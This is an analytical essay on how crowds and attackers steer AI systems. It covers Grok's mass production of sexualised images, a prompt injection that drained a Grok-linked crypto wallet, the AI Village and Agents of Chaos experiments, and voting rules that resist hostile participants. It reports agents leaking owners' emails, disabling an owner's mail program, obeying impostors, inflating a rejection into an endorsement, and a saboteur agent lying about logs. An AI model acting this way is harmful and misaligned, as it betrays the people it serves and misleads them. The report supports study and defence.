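There are two main estimates of the scale. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, put the total at 4.6 million images for the 11 days to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's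 AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this scales up to about 3.0 million.

If the sample was random, the sampling error in CCDH's 65% is less than one percentage point either way, so the estimates differ mostly because they counted different things. The newspaper's figure covers only women. CCDH included men and children and, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented, so the total may include some who asked for pictures of themselves.

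CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is more than 1,700 images a day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the figure at "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't support 23,000 as a minimum.

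Peryton Intelligence, a firm that monitors online hate, counted a peak of 199,612 requests on 2 January, four days after the launch (Briefly, *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*). CCDH's estimate implies an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so probably either Peryton counted a narrower set of requests or some requests produced several images.

The trend could grow this fast without anyone planning it because both the requests and the results were public. Anyone who saw an exchange learned that Grok would comply and what to type. "Start9" had spread through the Pokémon chat in the same way, but each request to Grok, like each prank on the remote-work bot, worked without anyone else joining in.

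Masnick and Bode recount that Musk joined in by asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and that he replied "perfect" to the result. He was making fun of himself, but he was also showing a huge audience what the feature could do. People on Twitch imitate high-status users more than other users, and Musk owned X, so his example probably encouraged some users, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

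### A paywall against a pile-on

On 9 January X restricted image requests through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical blocks to stop users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and switched the feature off in places where such images are illegal.

A paywall should deter casual participants in a pile-on fairly well, because few people will subscribe just to copy a joke once. It does less to stop people who mean to continue, because once they have subscribed to X, another request costs nothing extra, whereas in Freysa every message cost money. A payment record may make an abuser easier to identify, but only after the image is public. Lefkowitz, cited by Fontana and colleagues, audited 43 incidents and concluded that X had turned the feature into a source of income without dealing with the risk.

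It's hard to tell how much the restrictions reduced the abuse. By Peryton's count, requests had peaked a week before the paywall, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. CCDH's count ends the day before the paywall.

The best evidence comes from a later study by Fontana and colleagues, who collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. In about 50,000 of these, they could still retrieve an image from Grok. A model flagged 2,643 of the 50,000, and a person then checked each one. In 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,000, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of those, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

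The blocks did not work reliably. The drop from 65% to 3% doesn't show that they stopped most of the abuse, because CCDH counted every image with enough bare skin, while the later study required an explicit request. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell. They asked X for data in late 2025, and X refused.

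Many of the successful requests were for a small change to a photograph, not for nudity. A filter for forbidden words would miss these, so Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the original photograph, the request and the result together before anything appears in public.

A few accounts were responsible for much of the remaining abuse found in the study. Of the 839 users involved, 170 asked more than once, and they accounted for 56% of the 1,526 cases. The nine most active users accounted for about 310 cases, or about 34 each in 37 days, and their actual totals may be higher because the sample covered only part of Grok's traffic. Suspending those nine accounts early might have prevented a fifth of the cases, unless their owners had opened new ones. The January wave may have been less concentrated, since it included people trying out a trend, which they could do for free until the 9th.

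CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X had taken down a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform.

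### Regulators

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, Ofcom called X's restrictions a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate inquiry.

On 3 February Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom could still pursue X, which has duties under the Act because its users share content with one another, including in the public threads that helped the abuse spread.

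Ofcom announced in February that it would test X and Grok with its own accounts. On 14 October it narrowed the case to focus on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had found some pornography that accounts could access without proving their age, but that this problem was unrelated to the Grok reports and X had fixed it. Ofcom has made no findings yet, but could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

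The European Commission opened a case early in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect that week, though Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce its existing ones.

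### One reply and a wallet, May 2026

The third episode involved one person rather than a crowd. Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by posting on X, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. On 4 May 2026 a user got Grok to write a public reply containing a payment instruction. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order and sent tokens from Grok's wallet to an address the user had chosen.

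OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer said 80% of the money had come back. Rivera Campos's *How Grok got prompt-injected* (2026) reports that this happened only after token holders found out the attacker's real identity.

Bankr was mainly at fault. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that an earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left the protection out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger block. Bankr's developer also said that neither Bankr nor xAI staff controlled the wallet, which belonged to whoever controlled the X account. In practice, anyone who could influence what the account posted had some power over the wallet.

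The case is awkward for xAI because somebody else's program made a harmless reply harmful. xAI could train Grok not to write anything that looks like a payment order, but it can't know about every program that reads Grok's posts. The harm would have happened even if all of Grok's other users had been honest.

### Repeating after users again, August 2026

In August 2026, users found that Grok would repeat text from their profiles. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes how they got it to falsely accuse Musk of a serious crime and call for his assassination. The method resembled the "repeat after me" trick used on Tay in 2016, except that the text came from a profile instead of a message. As with Tay, others could easily copy what worked for one person.

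When users asked Grok for an explanation, its reply cited a "prompt-injection glitch". That fits what happened, but it is model output rather than a finding from an xAI investigation. xAI's July 2025 apology was better evidence because the company gave a time and a cause and admitted its own mistake.

### What xAI could stop and what it could undo

xAI had complete control over the cause of the July 2025 replies and removed it within a day. It could presumably have switched off public image editing just as quickly, but X took 11 days to put the feature behind a paywall and 16 to announce the blocks. The wallet was different, because xAI could change what Grok wrote but had no say over what Bankr's bot did with it.

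The financial loss was the easiest harm to repair. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, but the recipient can return most of the money. Deleting Grok's posts did not reach everyone who had read the false accusation about the woman in the screenshot, and the people in the altered photographs can't know who has kept copies.

### Users' conduct and xAI's choices

X blamed users for the images. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Police have arrested several users for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. In July 2026 xAI sued a user, while facing lawsuits from people who say it should be held responsible for the images its software made.

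The requests were deliberate, and most people who used Grok for images did not make them. In the sample from February and March, about 4% of the users who requested images accounted for all the confirmed cases.

The comparison with uploading is weak because someone who uploads an image already has it, whereas Grok made these images and published them from its own account. xAI chose to let strangers edit each other's photographs and to post the results in public. It had said the previous July that it was checking Grok's replies for hate speech before they were posted, so it was already familiar with the idea of checking before publication. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the company had removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The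 motive is her inference, but the results make it plain that Grok lacked effective safeguards.

Users chose whom to target and can be guilty of what they asked for, but that does not excuse xAI for the feature, whose design contributed greatly to the scale of the abuse. If Grok had sent its edits privately, some people would still have abused it, but others could not have learned how from its replies, and publishing an image would have taken another deliberate step.

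On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that they ignored years of warnings. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state's complaint describes the public thread as part of the problem: a parent posts a photograph of a child, a stranger replies asking Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the altered picture underneath.

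## AI Village and Agents of Chaos, 2025 and 2026: agents in open chat rooms

On X, Grok answers each request with a separate reply. In AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025, several agents read everyone's messages in one group chat while working on tasks that lasted for weeks. One spectator's message could therefore affect an agent's work for days.

### Four agents and their spectators

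AI Digest, a research group that tracks what AI can do, started AI Village with four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each had its own computer with internet access, and anyone could watch online. According to the project's FAQ, before each action, such as a click or a message, the model receives the organisers' instructions, the agent's own notes from earlier sessions, its latest actions and the recent chat.

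The organisers set goals by posting them in the chat. The first was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents raised $1,481 for one charity and $503 for another while running for about two hours a day.

Until August 2025 any spectator could write in the same chat. Some distracted the agents from the fundraiser. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a video game for one visitor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro taught maths in Spanish. The organisers had to introduce moderation earlier than they had planned. Many of these visitors were probably not hostile, but even a harmless request, such as one for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, takes an agent away from raising money.

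In late June the organisers told each agent to open an online shop and compete for the highest profit. Spectators helped by solving the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. AI Digest says Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to make a "Create store" button work, until a spectator pointed out that the shop's name was too long. This account comes from a summary that was written by a language model and gets some of the sales figures wrong.

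Other spectators invented market news. Accounts with names such as SEC Squirrel and POTUS_live announced a worldwide shift in demand towards Japanese bears. Gemini had been planning a T-shirt with a neural network blooming like a flower, but within nine minutes of the first message about bears it had switched to a bear. *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, a post by the model with corrections by the organisers, describes the switch. The organisers note that no other agent sold a product based on the fake news. Gemini came last, with a profit of $22, but its frequent misclicks explain that result at least as well as the change of design.

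Another spectator suggested that Claude Opus 4 adopt a "dark overlord" persona. The model wrote in that style for days, until an organiser asked it to stop.

### Closing the chat

Partway through the shop competition, the organisers closed the chat to spectators to see what strategies the agents would choose, and how well they would carry them out, without advice. They reopened it for a break in July and, according to AI Digest, told the agents that they didn't need to follow spectators' suggestions. In August they closed it again, and they have kept it for agents only since then. According to the FAQ, newer models no longer needed as much help by that point.

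The organisers' main aim was therefore to see more clearly what the agents could do by themselves, not to defend them against trolls. Helpful spectators made this as hard to judge as hostile ones did.

Outsiders can still reach the agents by email or through web pages, though according to the FAQ this is infrequent and agents often don't read their email. The organisers also now require an agent to get their approval before it contacts anyone who hasn't written to it first.

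The agents also lost useful help from spectators. Later in the shop competition, Gemini repeatedly blamed software bugs for its own mistakes and published an online appeal for help. A staff member eventually worked out that it was clicking in the wrong places. Spectators had solved a similar problem for Claude Opus 4 while the chat was open, and might have noticed this one sooner.

A second charity fundraiser in 2026 brought in $510, about a quarter of the first total, although the models were much more capable. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a less enthusiastic audience, since spectators had been the main source of donations. She thinks the audience was less enthusiastic partly because the chat was closed and partly because AI agents were less of a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents. Because the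 drop may have had several causes, it doesn't show how much the spectators' help was worth, but it suggests that people who could talk to the agents were more willing to give.

False information still spread among the agents after the chat closed. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a later project in which the agents offered charities a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the project they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

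AI Village could continue without messages from spectators, but some systems exist to carry out spectators' requests. AI Peter, a continuous YouTube stream of AI-generated scenes in the style of the cartoon *Family Guy*, turned viewers' ideas into episodes. TweakTown reports that in March 2024 a user described paying $4 for an episode in which one character screamed incoherently while another tried to list 50 bacterial infections. Viewers begged the host to skip it, but the stream was fully automatic. The user boasted of having halved the audience, though nobody seems to have checked this claim. Letting viewers vote to skip an episode would have helped while still allowing them to request episodes.

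### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents that, unlike the Village's, had private owners whose files a spectator might want. In February 2026 they set up six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Testers reached the agents through email and Discord, a group chat service. Each agent had a lasting memory, its own virtual computer and the ability to run commands and rewrite its own instructions.

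The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat services and other tools. The experiment deliberately let untrusted people talk to the agents, which OpenClaw's security guidance advises against. The results therefore show little about how a carefully configured agent would behave, but they are a reasonable guide to what can happen when an owner adds a personal assistant to a group chat.

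Many of the failures came from agents obeying people who were not their owners. The agents carried out most of these people's requests unless the requests looked obviously harmful. When one tester complained about a lost email and claimed to be short of time, an agent gave him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. A third request led an agent to disable its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret, although the message containing the secret remained on the email provider's server.

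Some testers gained more lasting control. One posed as an agent's owner in a new conversation, where the agent had no record of earlier suspicious requests, and got it to delete its memory and accept a new administrator. Another persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules kept in a document that the tester could still edit. The agent refused to follow new rules about half the time, but the tester reworded them until it complied. The agent removed people from the chat server and, without being asked, shared the document with another agent.

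Moral pressure also worked on an agent that had named several researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them rejected each remedy the agent offered as inadequate, until it had deleted its notes about them and agreed to leave the server. The owner then told the agent that the server belonged to it and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone, and the agent immediately agreed to stay.

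Other attempts failed. Agents refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents, forge an email's sender or alter stored messages. Two agents rejected an emailed claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. The claim was false, but they checked it by asking through one of those accounts, which an impostor would also have controlled. In another case, one agent warned a second that a tester was making the same suspicious request to both of them. The second agreed to stop helping the tester, though Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the decision in its memory.

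Several testers had tried to pose as the owner before one succeeded. As in Freysa, having more people led to more attempts, but one person carried out the successful attack.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents have no reliable way to track whom they serve, and that by default they satisfy whoever speaks "most urgently, recently, or coercively". They expect better engineering to fix some of the failures, but consider prompt injection a structural weakness of language models. Their case studies show that these failures can happen, but don't measure how often they do. The case studies also mostly involve one tester at a time, so they can't show what an agent does when many people want different things.

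### An aggregation rule that nobody wrote

A program that counts votes gives the same result regardless of their order or how forcefully people argue for them. A language model in a group chat predicts its next words from the whole shared context, with no separate counting step, so the order of the messages, their wording, the names attached to them and the number of repetitions can all affect whose request it follows. This leaves the operator with an unwritten aggregation rule that may change when they switch models.

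The input format adds to the problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, explain that models learn from conversations with a single user. The services they tested had no separate slots for different people, so software had to join everyone's messages into one block, with each sender's name added as ordinary text before the message.

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) shows how much the unstated rule for combining preferences can vary. Du gave three models two users' ratings of five options and asked for one recommendation. In one example, the first user rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. Choosing the option with the highest total gives C, by 10 to 8. Choosing the option with the highest minimum rating, which protects the less satisfied user, gives D, by 4 to 1.

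In 1,200 such conflicts, the models made a choice 93% to 98% of the time without being told which rule to use. With invented ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 95.5% of its choices and Claude Sonnet 5 in 43.9%. With real film ratings, the figures fell to 55.6% and 26.9%. Repeating the same prompt changed 8% to 20% of the recommendations, depending on the model. But all three models applied either rule perfectly when told which one to use.

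When the users kept the decision for themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked the users which they preferred. This is practical for two people choosing a restaurant, but a chat with hundreds of strangers may have nobody with the authority to answer.

### When numbers count and when they don't

The number of people on each side does influence a model. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then told each model that other models disagreed. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the group's wrong one.

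| What the other models answered | General knowledge | Advanced science | Factual recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave a wrong answer, one the correct answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four gave it with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four gave it with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

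On general knowledge questions, four wrong answers had about twice the effect of one. One correct answer helped but did not cancel out the wrong ones. The group was less persuasive when it expressed certainty and slightly more persuasive when it gave a short reason.

That last result may explain an episode Kozobarich describes from a game in AI Village. An agent admitted in the chat that it was secretly a saboteur, then denied having said it. When another agent produced the logs, the saboteur claimed that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. This was false, but the saboteur had given a reason as well as sounding confident, and other agents began to doubt the logs.

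The effect of the majority's size varies between models. In one test in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three. In another test, Qwen2-72B conformed more often when one of the six agents disagreed with the rest.

One person who repeats a message, or posts it from several accounts, may have some of the influence of a crowd. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Schuster and colleagues in which repeating a claim could reverse 13 models' preference for more credible sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) contrasts this with the newsroom two-source rule, which counts independent sources rather than how often a story appears. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider credibility and repetition weakened this bias, but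 among the Llama and OLMo models tested, it was sufficient only for the largest Llama.

Claimed authority can matter more than either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models accepted the same false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than to the user. Results that appeared to come from an official lookup tool were particularly influential. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), labels such as "expert" made models more likely to choose an answer whether it was right or wrong. AI Village's fake market reports may have been persuasive both because they were repeated and because they used official-sounding names.

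One long or sophisticated argument can also outweigh a majority. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) gives an example in which a model sided with one wrong but more capable agent against four correct ones. In another, a five-sentence argument for a wrong answer beat several one-sentence arguments for the right one. These individual examples don't show how often this happens.

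Speaking order affects an agent's influence, but the evidence is mixed on whether later messages have an advantage. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), where agents with conflicting preferences planned a trip, the second and third speakers' proposals were accepted more often than the first speaker's. The later speakers had heard the others' objections and could adapt. But *When Order Matters* (2026) found that a strong model had more influence in debates when it spoke first. The group's accuracy was 68.8% in that case, compared with 66.4% when the strong model spoke last.

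### Several users with conflicting requests

Most of these experiments test whether a model changes its answer to a question, which is not quite the same as choosing whose instructions to follow. Yang and colleagues tested that choice more directly with 26 models. In one task, users of different rank sent requests together, and the model had to decide which to accept and then carry them out. Conflicts between requests reduced accuracy for nearly every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%. The best models did much better than the older ones. However, the task gave models a clear hierarchy to follow, and strangers in a public chat usually have no agreed ranks.

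In another task, the model had to protect confidential information while serving people who were allowed to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds, so an agent that refuses the first request may still comply later. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users, compared with 84.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Li and Shi (2026) found a similar split in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, where agents represented one person while talking to another. Some models refused hostile requests but still did what the person they represented asked, while others refused that person's requests too.

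An operator could tell a model to resist pressure from the group, but this has the same drawback as closing AI Village's chat. Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of prompting a model for an immediate answer. The prompts that helped models keep correct answers also made them less likely to accept corrections. With the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers to general knowledge questions but accepted 15.3 points fewer of the group's corrections.

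Asking models to reason before answering improved both measures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer themselves. Gemini needed to check outside the chat whether bear T-shirts were selling, because it could not have worked that out by reasoning alone.

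## How rules for combining crowd input hold up against hostile groups

An operator can have ordinary software combine a crowd's inputs before they reach the language model, so that the model doesn't settle disputes by an unwritten rule. The aggregation rule the operator chooses largely determines how many hostile inputs it takes to control the agent.

To compare the rules, suppose that 1,000 honest inputs arrive for a single decision, split 400, 300, 200 and 100 between options A, B, C and D. A hostile group then adds 401 inputs, all for a fifth option, E, which no honest participant wants. These make up 28.6% of the new total of 1,401.

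### Random draws and plurality votes

The simplest rule executes one input drawn at random, which is roughly what anarchy mode did in Twitch Plays Pokémon. This rule selects E in 28.6% of draws, no matter how the honest inputs divide.

A plurality rule, such as democracy mode, executes the most frequent input in each time window. The hostile group now beats A by 401 to 400, and it keeps winning while the honest participants stay divided this way. If they all agreed on A, the group would need 1,001 inputs to win. In general, if the leading honest option has a share *a* of the honest inputs, the group needs just over *a*/(1 + *a*) of the total. This is 28.6% when *a* is 40% and 16.7% when *a* is 20%.

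The group needs far fewer inputs if it settles for an option that some honest people already want. Making B beat A takes 101 hostile inputs, or 9.2% of the total.

The safer rule depends partly on whether the crowd can undo a mistake. Suppose a path has 20 steps, one wrong move is fatal, and every honest input is right. If 1% of inputs come from griefers, choosing an input at random at each step gets the crowd through with probability 0.99^20, or 82%. If 28.6% do, the probability falls to 0.714^20, or about 0.1%. A plurality vote succeeds every time in both cases because the honest participants agree. But a hostile group needs to win only one vote to end the run. If the honest participants are unsure at one step and split 400/300/200/100, 401 hostile inputs for the same wrong move are enough.

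Random draws can hold up better than plurality where people can reverse a wrong move. With the honest inputs split, the hostile group controls 28.6% of moves under random draws and all of them under plurality.

### Supermajorities

Under a supermajority rule, the agent acts only if one option gets more than a fixed share of the inputs, such as two-thirds. Otherwise it does nothing. With a two-thirds threshold and 1,000 honest inputs, a hostile group would need 2,001 inputs to make the agent choose E, but only 500 to stop it from acting, even if the honest participants all agreed. If the honest participants split 400/300/200/100, the agent does nothing even without hostile inputs.

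*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) treats resistance to fake voters as a trade-off between safety and liveness. In its strict form, safety means that fake voters can't change the status quo against the wishes of the honest majority. Liveness means that honest voters can change it if they all agree, whatever the fake voters do.

Suppose that fake voters make up a share σ of everyone voting. If they all back a change and exactly half of the honest voters join them, the change gets σ + (1 − σ)/2 of the votes, which equals (1 + σ)/2. Since there is no honest majority for it, a safe threshold must be at least this high. Liveness requires the honest voters' whole share, 1 − σ, to exceed the threshold. Both conditions can hold only if

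1 − σ > (1 + σ)/2, which means σ < 1/3.

With 401 hostile votes, any threshold from 64.3% to just below 71.4% works, so two-thirds is suitable. A change then needs 935 of the 1,401 votes. To pass a change, the hostile group would have to win over 534 of the 1,000 honest voters, a majority. Honest voters could pass a change that the whole group opposes if 935 of them agreed.

This assumes that everyone votes. If a share μ of all participants are honest people who stay silent, Meir and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee both properties unless 3σ + 2μ < 1. With 401 fake voters and 1,000 honest people, the guarantee fails if 99 of the honest people don't vote. The silent people count double because in the worst case they all disagree with the honest people who vote. If the honest people who vote are a random sample, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, so up to 197 can stay silent.

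Real turnout is often much lower. The paper mentions a budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people voted. At that turnout, the stricter condition fails even without fake voters.

An operator could instead add phantom votes for doing nothing and then hold a plurality vote. With only one proposed change, this is equivalent to requiring a supermajority. With several proposed changes, phantom votes can't provide both guarantees once fake voters exceed 20%, but a supermajority rule can provide them with up to a third fake voters.

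### One leader or a small panel

A leader rule puts one participant in control for a while. If software picks each leader by drawing one of the 1,401 inputs at random, the hostile group leads 28.6% of the time, the same share of control it gets when software draws an input for every move. But the harm comes in fewer, longer stretches. If one leader controls all 20 steps of the fatal path, the crowd has a 71.4% chance of getting through. If the leader changes every five steps, the chance falls to about 26%.

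The drawback is that a hostile leader can carry out a plan. Deleting a creature in *Pokémon Red* takes several menu choices in a row, which is easy for one person in control but impossible with a few scattered inputs. Electing the leader by plurality doesn't solve this, because if honest voters split among several candidates, 401 votes may give the hostile group control for a whole term instead of a single move.

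A random panel is a compromise between a leader and a full vote. If software draws 25 of the 1,401 participants and the honest members agree, the hostile members outvote them about 1% of the time. On a panel of five, this happens about 15% of the time. With a fresh panel of 25 at each of the 20 steps, the honest side has about an 80% chance of winning every vote. A full vote is still safer, because the hostile 28.6% can never outvote a united honest side. When the honest side is split, a panel tends to reproduce the split, and E wins about as often as A.

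With a panel, an operator can check 25 identities more thoroughly than 1,401, and the 25 people can discuss a decision. Panels therefore suit occasional decisions better than moves every few seconds.

### The median

When the choice is a number, the agent can use the median, the middle value when all the inputs are put in order. Suppose A, B, C and D are snack prices of $1, $2, $3 and $4. The honest median and average are both $2. If 401 hostile customers all enter $1,000, the average jumps to about $288, but the median rises only to $3. If they all enter zero, the median falls to $1. The group can move the price within the range that honest customers suggested, but it needs 1,001 inputs to be sure of setting any price it likes.

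A hostile group that makes up a share σ of the crowd, with σ below one half, can move the median from the middle of the honest values to a fraction 1/(2(1 − σ)) of the way up the ordered list of those values, or equally far down. For example, a hostile share of 28.6% can move it to 70% of the way up. The median therefore protects well against absurd values, but less well when honest opinion varies widely.

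Phantom votes help here too. If software adds 401 votes for the current price, the 401 hostile customers can't push the result outside the range between that price and the honest median. The honest customers can still set any price they all agree on, and the limit on fake voters is again one-third.

The median doesn't work for choices like "up" or "left", which have no natural order. It also protects less well when a crowd decides several things separately. In an example from Meir and colleagues, 60 honest voters face three yes-or-no proposals. Each voter wants one proposal and opposes the other two, and each proposal has 20 supporters. If 21 fake voters want all three, every proposal passes by 41 votes to 40. The fake voters are only 26% of the total, but they pass a combination that no honest voter wanted.

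| Rule | What 401 hostile inputs achieve against 1,000 honest ones | Hostile inputs needed for full control |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 28.6% of actions | No number is enough |
| Plurality, honest inputs split 400/300/200/100 | Every action | 401 |
| Plurality, honest inputs agreed | Nothing | 1,001 |
| Two-thirds supermajority, honest inputs agreed | Nothing | 2,001 to act, 500 to block |
| Leader drawn at random | 28.6% of terms, with full control in each | No number is enough |
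| Panel of 25, honest members agreed | About 1% of decisions | No number is enough |
| Median | A shift within the honest range | 1,001 |

### Counting messages and counting people

All these figures are for inputs, and one person can send many. If the software counts every message, 41 people sending ten each can supply the 401 hostile inputs, and so can one person with a script. If it counts only the latest message from each account, the group needs 401 accounts, which might cost about $40 at ten cents each. Counting accounts also stops an honest participant who types constantly from outweighing many who type once.

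In 1999, Garry Kasparov played an online chess game against the public, which chose its moves by plurality vote. Near the end, when the public's position was already lost, a move that gave away its queen came first in the vote. Microsoft, which hosted the game, found ballot stuffing and discarded all the votes for that move. The schedule allowed six hours to validate each vote, but an agent that acts every few seconds doesn't have that much time.

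*Multi-User Input Filters*, a note on Twitch Plays Pokémon, suggests two ways to use timing to make spam less effective. In one, votes count for a command during a green light and against it during a red light, and the lights change at random. In the other, the software splits a ten-second window into five parts and favours commands with steady support across all of them. The note doesn't test either idea. A red light might help attackers on a stream with a 25-second lag, since a script can react to a signal faster than people watching delayed video. A script could easily fake steady support, but favouring it would stop a brief burst of copying from winning a vote.

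### Legion

Three years before Twitch Plays Pokémon, Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*, compared five ways for several people to share one set of controls. Their system, Legion, sent live video of a computer screen to workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and passed their key presses and clicks back to the computer. It could combine them as follows:

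- Solo: one worker has control throughout.
- Mob: every input goes through in order of arrival, much as in anarchy mode.
- Vote: every second, the software executes the most popular input, giving more weight to workers who have tended to agree with the crowd.
- Active: a worker chosen at random has control until they stop sending inputs for five seconds.
- Leader: every second, control goes to the worker who has agreed most with the crowd.

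In one task, workers steered a small robot around obstacles to a tea kettle. The robot drifted left when they told it to go straight. In the other task, they copied a handwritten table into a spreadsheet. Each method had ten trials per task, with a limit of ten minutes. The times in the table are for successful trials.

| Method | Robot reached the kettle | Average time | Spreadsheet completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
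| Solo | 4 of 10 | 56 seconds | Not tested |
| Mob | 8 of 10 | 206 seconds | Not tested |
| Vote | 8 of 10 | 232 seconds | 0 of 10 |
| Active | 10 of 10 | 166 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| Leader | 10 of 10 | 102 seconds | 9 of 10 |

Solo was fast when it worked, but most workers who didn't finish quickly left. Voting did no better than mob rule with the robot and failed completely with the spreadsheet, where workers could fill in the cells in many orders. Votes split among several sensible plans, and the winning inputs might belong to different plans, whereas a single person in control could at least finish what they had started.

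Nobody tried to sabotage these trials, and only about three workers voted in a typical second of the robot task, so the results are better evidence about coordination than about attacks. But when honest workers split their votes this finely, a plurality vote would be easy to hijack, because two workers who agreed with each other could often outvote the rest.

The leader method depends on a crowd-agreement score. Each second, Legion compares the mix of inputs from one worker with the mix from the whole crowd. The comparison gives 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The worker's score then becomes

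new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × agreement,

where α is a number below 1 that sets how much the past counts.

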